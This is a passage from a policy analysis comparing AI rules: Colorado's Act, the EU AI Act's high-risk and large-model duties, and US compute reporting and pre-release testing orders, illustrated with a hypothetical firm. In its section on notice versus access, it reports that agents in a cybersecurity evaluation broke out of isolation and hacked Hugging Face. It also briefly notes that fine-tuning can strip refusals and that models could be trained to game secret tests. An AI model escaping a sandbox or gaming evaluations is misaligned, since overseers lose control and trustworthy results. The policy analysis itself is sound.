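The Act already addresses part of this complaint. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected before suing. But this grace period is not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations, and the Chamber wants the rules to make clear that isolated errors do not count as either.

The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay think the protections are too weak, and they submitted joint comments in October asking for stronger rules. The rules can improve notices and explanations, but they are unlikely to bring back the yearly checks for discrimination that the legislature just removed.

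Ordinary discrimination law still applies. Under the 2026 Act, courts can hold both developers and deployers liable for discriminatory decisions and divide the fault between them. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own conduct. But a rejected applicant who sues will have a harder time proving a pattern of discrimination if the company was never required to check for one.

From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation.

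## The EU's checks on high-risk systems and its relief for small companies

The EU's AI Act requires a stricter version of the self-assessment that Colorado abandoned. A company that makes a hiring or credit-scoring tool must document it, check it against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it complies before the tool is first sold or used. Small companies get simpler forms and lower fines, but no exemption like the one Colorado planned. None of these duties has begun, because in July 2026, days before the first were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for products.

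### Which systems are high-risk

The Act lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, covered by a safety law that already provides for outside checks.

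Most duties fall on the provider. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. Suppose Pellworth opens an office in Dublin and ranks applicants there with its own tool. It is then a provider as well as a deployer, even if it never sells the tool. (The largest general-purpose models have separate duties.)

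A system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. Pellworth can't use this exception, because its tool evaluates individual people. The provider decides whether the exception applies, much as employers do under New York's law, but a provider that claims it must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the register entry by removing the summary of the provider's reasons. Officials can still ask for the full assessment, and they have a list of companies to ask, which New York's department lacks.

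### What the provider must produce

The work starts with risk management, which Taylor Wessing describes as a continuous process. Pellworth must identify the harm its tool could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce that harm, test the result, and revise the analysis as it learns more. If it finds the impact ratio of 0.67 for women, it must examine the cause and take suitable steps against any bias. The Act sets no minimum ratio, so Pellworth must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision in writing.

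Testing for ethnic bias requires data that EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets both providers and deployers use such data for this purpose, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

Pellworth must then prepare technical documentation that describes how the tool works, what data went into it, how Pellworth tested it and how people are to oversee it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, this file must exist before the system goes on sale and must stay up to date. The tool must also record events automatically throughout its life. Pellworth's logs might show which version scored an applicant, and when.

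The quality management system is a company's written procedures for designing, testing and changing its AI systems, handling data and reporting incidents. It also names the people responsible for each.

After the conformity assessment, Pellworth signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The public can read most entries. Entries for tools used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section, and tools for critical infrastructure appear only in national registers. Once the tool is in use, Pellworth must monitor it and report serious incidents.

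Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality system's documents, the declaration and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. Logs must be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. An applicant who sues Pellworth nine months after a rejection might therefore find a thorough description of the tool but no record of what it did with her application. The ten years start when the system goes on sale or into use, whereas Colorado's 2024 Act counts from the last use. If a tool is used unchanged for twelve years, the EU duty to keep its documents therefore ends while it is still in use.

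A company that buys a high-risk system has fewer duties than the vendor. The 30-person lender from the Colorado example would have to follow the vendor's instructions, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and assign someone competent to oversee it. Because the tool scores people for credit, the lender would also have to assess its effect on their fundamental rights before first using it, even though the lender is small.

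Retraining the tool on the lender's own data could bring much more work. If the vendor had not planned for that change and it affected the tool's compliance, the lender would become the provider and need the whole file described above. The Omnibus would then require the original vendor to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing.

### Who checks the system

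A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out when a provider needs one:

| System | Who assesses it before sale or use |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
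| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

In a self-check, Pellworth compares its quality system and then its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and finally compares its actual development process with the documentation. The engineer who built the tool may do all of this. A notified body reviews the same documents from outside, can ask for further tests, and continues to supervise the quality system after approving it. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, as in New York, but the member state must first have checked the body's competence and independence.

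Most listed uses fall under self-assessment because professional certifiers know product safety, and the risks of a hiring or benefits tool are different. An expert on lifts is not obviously qualified to judge whether a ranking tool treats women fairly. In the reasons attached to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council accept that outside assessment matters for complex and risky systems, but they limit it "at least in an initial phase". The Commission may later extend it to other uses if self-checks work poorly and enough notified bodies are ready.

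The self-check is harder to fudge than Colorado's would have been, because the provider must cover a fixed list of subjects and sign for the result. A provider that later substantially modifies the system must repeat the assessment, but changes that a self-learning system makes within limits set at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

Officials can check systems afterwards. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Pellworth's hiring tool is one of these, so the AI Office could demand the tool's file, inspect Pellworth's premises in the EU and order access to the tool.

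### Relief for small and mid-sized companies

The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. In 2026 the Omnibus added a category of small mid-caps, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Pellworth, with 300 employees, belongs to the new category if its turnover is €100 million.

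| Relief | Small and medium-sized companies | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| Quality system in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of parts of the quality system | Yes, if independent of other companies | No |
| Reduced fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No |
| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes | Yes | Only to the AI Office's sandbox |
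| Lower ceiling on fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |

Before 2026, only microenterprises (those with fewer than ten staff) could use the simplified quality system. The reduced fees will help few companies, because a provider that assesses itself pays no fee to a notified body.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before releasing it. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. The Omnibus gives every member state until August 2, 2027 to have a sandbox running, alone or with other states, and lets the AI Office open its own.

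The change to fines is worth the most to Pellworth. A large company that breaches a provider's duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the limit is whichever is lower, so Pellworth's maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. For practices that the Act bans, a mid-cap still faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

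The requirements for the AI system itself are the same for everyone. A start-up with eight employees has to manage risks, test its data for bias, keep logs, complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, register, and keep its documents for ten years, just as a multinational does. The Omnibus requires even a smaller quality system to be rigorous enough to make the AI system comply.

### What compliance may cost

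The European Commission had a team led by the think tank CEPS estimate the costs in 2021, while it was preparing its proposal. The team estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical AI system, costing €170,000 to develop, would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17 percent of the development cost. The largest amounts were for accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

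These were estimates of working time and wages, not records of actual spending, and they assumed that a company did none of the required work already. The Commission's proposal put the costs for the same €170,000 system much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The added cost depends heavily on how much testing and documentation a careful developer would have done without a law.

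Within months, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost to Europe at €31 billion over five years and warned that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that the 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps 5 to 15 percent of all AI, and only to companies starting from nothing. The €400,000 is close to the highest estimate for setting up a quality system and maintaining it for a year, so it is a poor guide to what the average company would pay, and most of it is a one-time cost. But a start-up selling its first product typically has no quality system yet, so it would have to set one up.

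Articles still quote the figures without their assumptions. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, October 2026) gives a cost of about €29,300 per system per year, which matches the CEPS estimate. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. Nobody can yet compare these figures with actual costs under the Act, because the duties have not started.

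The 2021 estimates do show why size matters. Suppose a small company sells one high-risk system and a large one sells twenty, and that both already have a quality system that costs the same to maintain:

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €2 million | €200 million |
| Maintaining the quality system | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Requirements for each system, at €29,277 | €29,277 | €585,540 |
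| Total per year | €100,677 | €656,940 |
| Total per system | €100,677 | €32,847 |
| Share of turnover | 5.0% | 0.3% |

A large company's quality system would cost more than a small one's, so the table exaggerates the gap somewhat. But even if the simplified version halved the small company's maintenance costs, the company would still spend 3.2 percent of its turnover, about ten times the large company's share. Setting up the system would cost at least another €193,000, nearly a tenth of a year's turnover. The simplified quality system therefore targets the right cost, though it can't remove most of the disadvantage.

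### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mondaq reports that negotiators failed to reach an agreement expected in April because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law. Parliament adopted the final text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

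The duties for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI in products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2, 2028.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If Pellworth starts using its tool in Dublin in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it may never have to produce the file. Later copies of an existing model are also exempt. Systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and put off improvements.

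The European Parliament and Council defend the delay on the grounds that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what officials would accept, and might have had to pay to redo the work. The legislators extended relief to mid-caps because a growing company would otherwise face the full rules for large companies as soon as it outgrew the small-business category.

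The delay hurts people who apply for jobs or loans, because companies can sell the tools that judge them without these checks for sixteen more months. Critics of the Act's burden are also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Mills likewise notes that companies have gained time but their costs have not fallen. That is broadly right for large companies, but it understates the change for a company like Pellworth, whose largest possible fine for breaching its provider duties fell by four fifths.

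### Standards and notified bodies

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act. Without them, Pellworth must decide what counts as adequate accuracy or representative data, and an official may later disagree. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed. The Commission may issue common specifications instead, and it has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss.

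The delay affects biometrics more severely. A maker of face recognition software may assess its own product only if it has fully applied standards or common specifications. If neither exists by December 2027, every such maker will need a notified body to do the assessment, and a shortage of these bodies would keep new products off the market.

To speed up designation, the Omnibus lets an assessor apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product safety law, if the product safety law allows a single application. Bodies already designated under the product safety laws may assess high-risk AI in those products for now, if they have passed a review of their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028. A new list of codes lets member states approve an assessor only for particular kinds of AI, such as emotion recognition or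 systems that process images.

The adopted law sets fixed start dates. The Commission had proposed linking them to the readiness of standards and guidance, with a final deadline. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after release is due by September 2, 2027, which would leave providers of hiring and credit tools three months to use it before their start date.

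## The US rule on reporting large training runs, and its voluntary successor

The EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is used for. President Biden's October 2023 order instead required developers to report training runs based on how much computation they planned to use, so officials would learn about a model months before it existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule. In 2026 his administration began asking developers for access to new models shortly before release, on officially voluntary terms.

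### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

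A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit that description. The order therefore set technical thresholds, which the department was to update over time:

- More than 10^26 operations of training compute for most models.
- More than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.
- A theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, with fast connections between its machines.

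The biological threshold addressed the gap that Pellworth's virus model illustrated earlier. Slightly more training would have made that model reportable.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster this large had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models.

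The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act lets the president demand information and reports from companies, partly to study whether American industry can meet the military's needs.

The department explained how this applied to AI in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using them. This reasoning justifies requiring companies to provide information better than it would justify controlling commercial products, and the proposed rule only required information. It gave officials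 no power to stop a training run or require changes to a model.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models. The proposed rule would have made the reporting regular.

The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It applied to universities and non-profits, but not to foreign laboratories training models abroad, however capable the models.

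Companies would have reported by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months. Suppose Pellworth decides in March to start a run of slightly more than 10^26 FLOP on September 1. Its April notification covers plans up to October 15, so the government hears about the run four and a half months before it starts. A company that planned far enough ahead would have given between three and six months' notice. But if Pellworth decided in May to start in June, its first notification would be due in July, after training had begun.

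The first email could be short. The bureau would then send questions, and Pellworth would have 30 days to answer them. They had to cover at least:

- training activities, and how the company protects them from attack;
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), and how the company guards them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or expose its dangerous abilities, and what the company has done in response;
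- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

If the answers were incomplete, Pellworth would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer a request for clarification, unless the bureau granted more time. After a quarter with something to report, it would have to keep reporting, or confirm that it had nothing new, until it had filed seven confirmations in a row.

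The rule called for test results but did not require any particular test. For a run that had not started, the company could describe only its plans, and test results would follow in later reports. The public would have seen none of this, because the Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. At an illustrative $150 an hour, each company would spend $50,000 a year. That is about 0.04 percent of the cost of chip time for a run at the threshold, which is $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the true burden were ten times as large, the expense would be negligible for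 most companies able to afford the run.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, supported the effort but asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly (CCIA, 2024). That would have saved some paperwork but given the government much less warning. If each report still covered only the next six months, a twice-yearly report could arrive just one day before a run started, and with yearly reports a three-month run could begin and end before the government heard of it. Making each report cover a longer period would have fixed this, although companies' plans are less reliable further ahead.

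### The revocation

Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that revoked a list of Biden's measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The proposed rule had cited Biden's order as part of its authority and never became final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

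The department therefore never ran the quarterly system, and it is unknown whether companies would have reported honestly or officials would have used the answers well. The January 2024 survey collected some information, but its results are confidential. The government's power to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, which Trump's order did not change, so a later president could try to revive quarterly reporting.

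### The case for compute thresholds

Training compute is fairly easy to measure. An inspector can compare an estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on chips and running time, and ask about any discrepancy. There is no comparably simple measure of how dangerous a model is.

Developers also know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, because they must reserve the chips and electricity. A notification duty based on compute can therefore apply before training, while one triggered by a model's abilities can't apply until there is a model to test.

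The last advantage is that a high threshold applies to few companies. In September 2024 the department believed that 10^26 FLOP exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". But a fixed threshold covers more models as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It estimated that only a few, including xAI's Grok 3, were above 10^26.

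Those are the most recent counts with a firm basis. Both must be higher by now, but outsiders can't determine the current numbers exactly because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. It also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. The number of new models covered would then be steadier, at about 14 to 16 a year.

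### The objections, and how well the replies work

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in two years, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold.

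Officials can update the threshold, as Biden's order told them to, but they would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. The department expected its updates to limit how many more companies the rule would cover, which suggests it was thinking mainly of raising the threshold. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but less sense if the aim is to watch every model with a known dangerous ability.

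Fine-tuning can change a finished model with little compute. If Pellworth publishes its model's weights, another company could spend 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute, on training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and would not have to report this.

Pellworth, however, would already have reported the original model. The proposed rule's definition addressed this problem by including models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, whatever safeguards they came with. Officials could therefore have asked Pellworth what its model might do without its safeguards. This would not solve the problem if the original model came from a foreign developer or was itself below the threshold.

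In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to give it some of the larger model's abilities. Suppose Pellworth trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens generated by its flagship model. Training it takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula used earlier, less than half a percent of the threshold.

Somebody had to train the larger model, so officials would have had a chance to learn about the abilities from that model first. They would not know how many smaller models had copied those abilities or who had those models. A rule could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, but a developer that uses a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it.

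**Compute spent when a model runs.** A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, but a training threshold doesn't count the compute this takes. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from Pellworth's 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10^15 operations. If a customer lets the model work through a million tokens, the total is about 10^18, a thousand times as much, while the training compute stays the same.

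Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to work this way, and a rule can count that as training. Reports on large clusters would also have shown who had the chips to run many copies of a model at once. But the threshold can't account for how much a customer will spend on a single problem, so testers have to find out what the model can do when given plenty of time.

The proposed rule applied to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, but it did not state clearly whether successive runs on the same model should be added together. Pellworth might have trained its model to 9 × 10^25 operations, saved it, and described the rest of the training as a new run. The department could have replied that the rule defined training broadly, to include both pre-training and fine-tuning. It would have been safer to require companies to add up all the compute, as the FRONTIER Act and the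 EU's AI Act do.

The cluster threshold would not have solved the problem, because the 32,000 chips that could finish Pellworth's run in three months have less than a third of the computing power that makes a cluster reportable. Developers could also split the cluster. Biden's order counted only machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. The proposed rule dropped the single-site condition but raised the required connection speed to 300 gigabits per second.

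A competent agency could mostly handle algorithmic progress and split training runs by drafting the rule carefully and keeping it up to date. Distillation and heavy use of compute after training are harder to address because they weaken the link between training compute and danger. These problems support Heim and Koessler's advice against using compute alone to choose safeguards. The 2024 proposal was consistent with that advice, since developers who crossed the threshold would only have had to answer questions.

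### The testing agreements of May 2026

After the revocation, the government still had voluntary agreements to test some developers' models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these agreements continue under updated terms.

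On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide.

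This gives officials better evidence about a model than any form could. But a developer can decline to sign. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests and results. The number of evaluations measures the centre's activity, but not how often a test changed a model or delayed a release.

### Executive Order 14409

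Trump signed a broader order on June 2, 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces it to Anthropic's April announcement that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough hacking abilities. Much of it concerns protecting government networks and fixing software flaws. The section on new models, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

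One measure in the order is a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order sets no compute threshold.

The other is a voluntary framework under which developers may ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

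Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be earlier than the public release, though news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework as the order describes it. A draft had allowed up to 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow product releases.

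The order also bars reading this section as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme anyway without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. Biden's order did rely on a specific statute for its mandatory reports.

### Notice before training and access before release

Access before release is not a later version of the same duty. The government learns different things at different times:

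| | 2024 proposed rule | 2026 testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned run above 10^26 FLOP, or a large cluster | The developer's agreement with CAISI | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Timing | Usually three to six months before training | Before release, and again afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What officials get | Plans, security measures and the company's test results | A model to test | A model to test |
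| Required by law | Yes, if the rule had become final | No | No |

Suppose Pellworth starts its run on September 1, finishes at the end of November, spends the winter on further training and tests, and plans to give the model to trusted partners on March 1. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have known about the run on April 15, before the run began. Under the 2026 order, the government gets access on January 30 at the earliest, more than nine months later. By then, Pellworth has already spent its $140 million and customers may be waiting.

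Early notice gives officials time to prepare the right tests and to ask about security before there are any weights to steal. Late access shows them what the model can do, but only after any harm it has caused inside the company or during testing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. METR found that the agents responsible had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. A test in the last 30 days before release could not have prevented the hack.

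*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark of dangerous abilities is a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was. This is convincing for deciding whether a finished model is dangerous, because a good test avoids most of the objections to compute thresholds. It would flag a small distilled model that can break into a power company, whatever its training compute. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the new framework would not cover Pellworth's virus model, which Biden's order would have caught if the model had received slightly more training. Officials could also combine the two methods, using compute to anticipate which models are coming and tests to identify which of them are concerning.

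### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework by its deadline of August 1 but kept it secret. On August 4 it reviewed a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

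More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their concern that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, which have seen the framework, over smaller and open-source developers, most of which have not. Accounts differ on how fully smaller developers were excluded, since Forlini's sources mention "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting. A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't plan its releases around the answer without seeing the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how far industry had influenced the text.

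The administration has good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass or fail them, and hostile governments could learn which attacks American officials fear most. But these risks do not explain why it also hides how long a review lasts, what happens when a model proves dangerous, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the classified tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal also responds to the lack of any outside check for mistakes by the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Adding an assessor would take time and money, though the research centres already have the necessary staff and secure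 facilities.

Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Anthropic worked with officials on security before making them available again. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. In early July the administration allowed OpenAI to release the model widely, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded in June that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice.

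These events are good evidence that companies are under pressure, but weaker evidence of a licensing system, which would normally have known criteria, a formal decision and a right of appeal. A company that has just watched a competitor lose access to its customers has a strong reason to accept a request, whatever the order says about licensing. Companies may therefore face some of the burden of a licence without its protections. The Center for American Progress, a group critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that nothing in public view would stop a president from approving one company's model and blocking a rival's, or from naming one political party a trusted partner and refusing the other. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

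The voluntary design also leaves gaps, even if the large developers take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that important models could escape review if their developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that attackers could target the sensitive information developers hand over. The 2024 proposal would have created a similar target, and the Commerce Department had asked for advice on storing the reports safely.

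## The EU's notification duty for the largest models

The EU requires the kind of notice that the United States proposed and then dropped. Since August 2, 2025, a company that expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model for the EU market has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The model then comes under the AI Act's strictest rules for models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2, 2026. In early December, the Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

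### The two tiers of general-purpose models

The Act treats a model separately from the products that use it, so Pellworth has one set of duties for its hiring tool and another for the language model the tool runs on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

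Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however large it is. The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

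The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation in the lower tier, but that exemption doesn't apply in the upper tier.

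A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies.

The duties apply to foreign companies too. Pellworth sells online access to its model in the EU, so it must comply and appoint a representative there.

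### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the notification deadline at two weeks after a model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

Pellworth's flagship, at about 10^26 FLOP, is far above the threshold. A smaller model shows how much the counting rules can matter. Pellworth plans to train one with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, starting on June 1. The 500-billion-parameter flagship generated one trillion of those tokens. It produced two trillion in total, and Pellworth kept the better half.

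| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 parameters × 1.4 × 10^13 tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) parameters × (2 × 10^12) tokens | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Planned amount | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.09 × 10^25 |

Pre-training alone is below the threshold, but the guidelines count nearly all computation that adds to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic text that is not publicly available, even the half that Pellworth discarded. Pellworth can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the original training of the flagship.

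If Pellworth's engineers finish this estimate on March 10, the company must notify the Commission by March 24, almost ten weeks before the run starts. It can't wait until the model passes 10^25 FLOP. Pellworth might try to gain time by delaying the estimate until May 31, which would move the deadline to June 14, two weeks into training. But officials could argue that the company already knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips.

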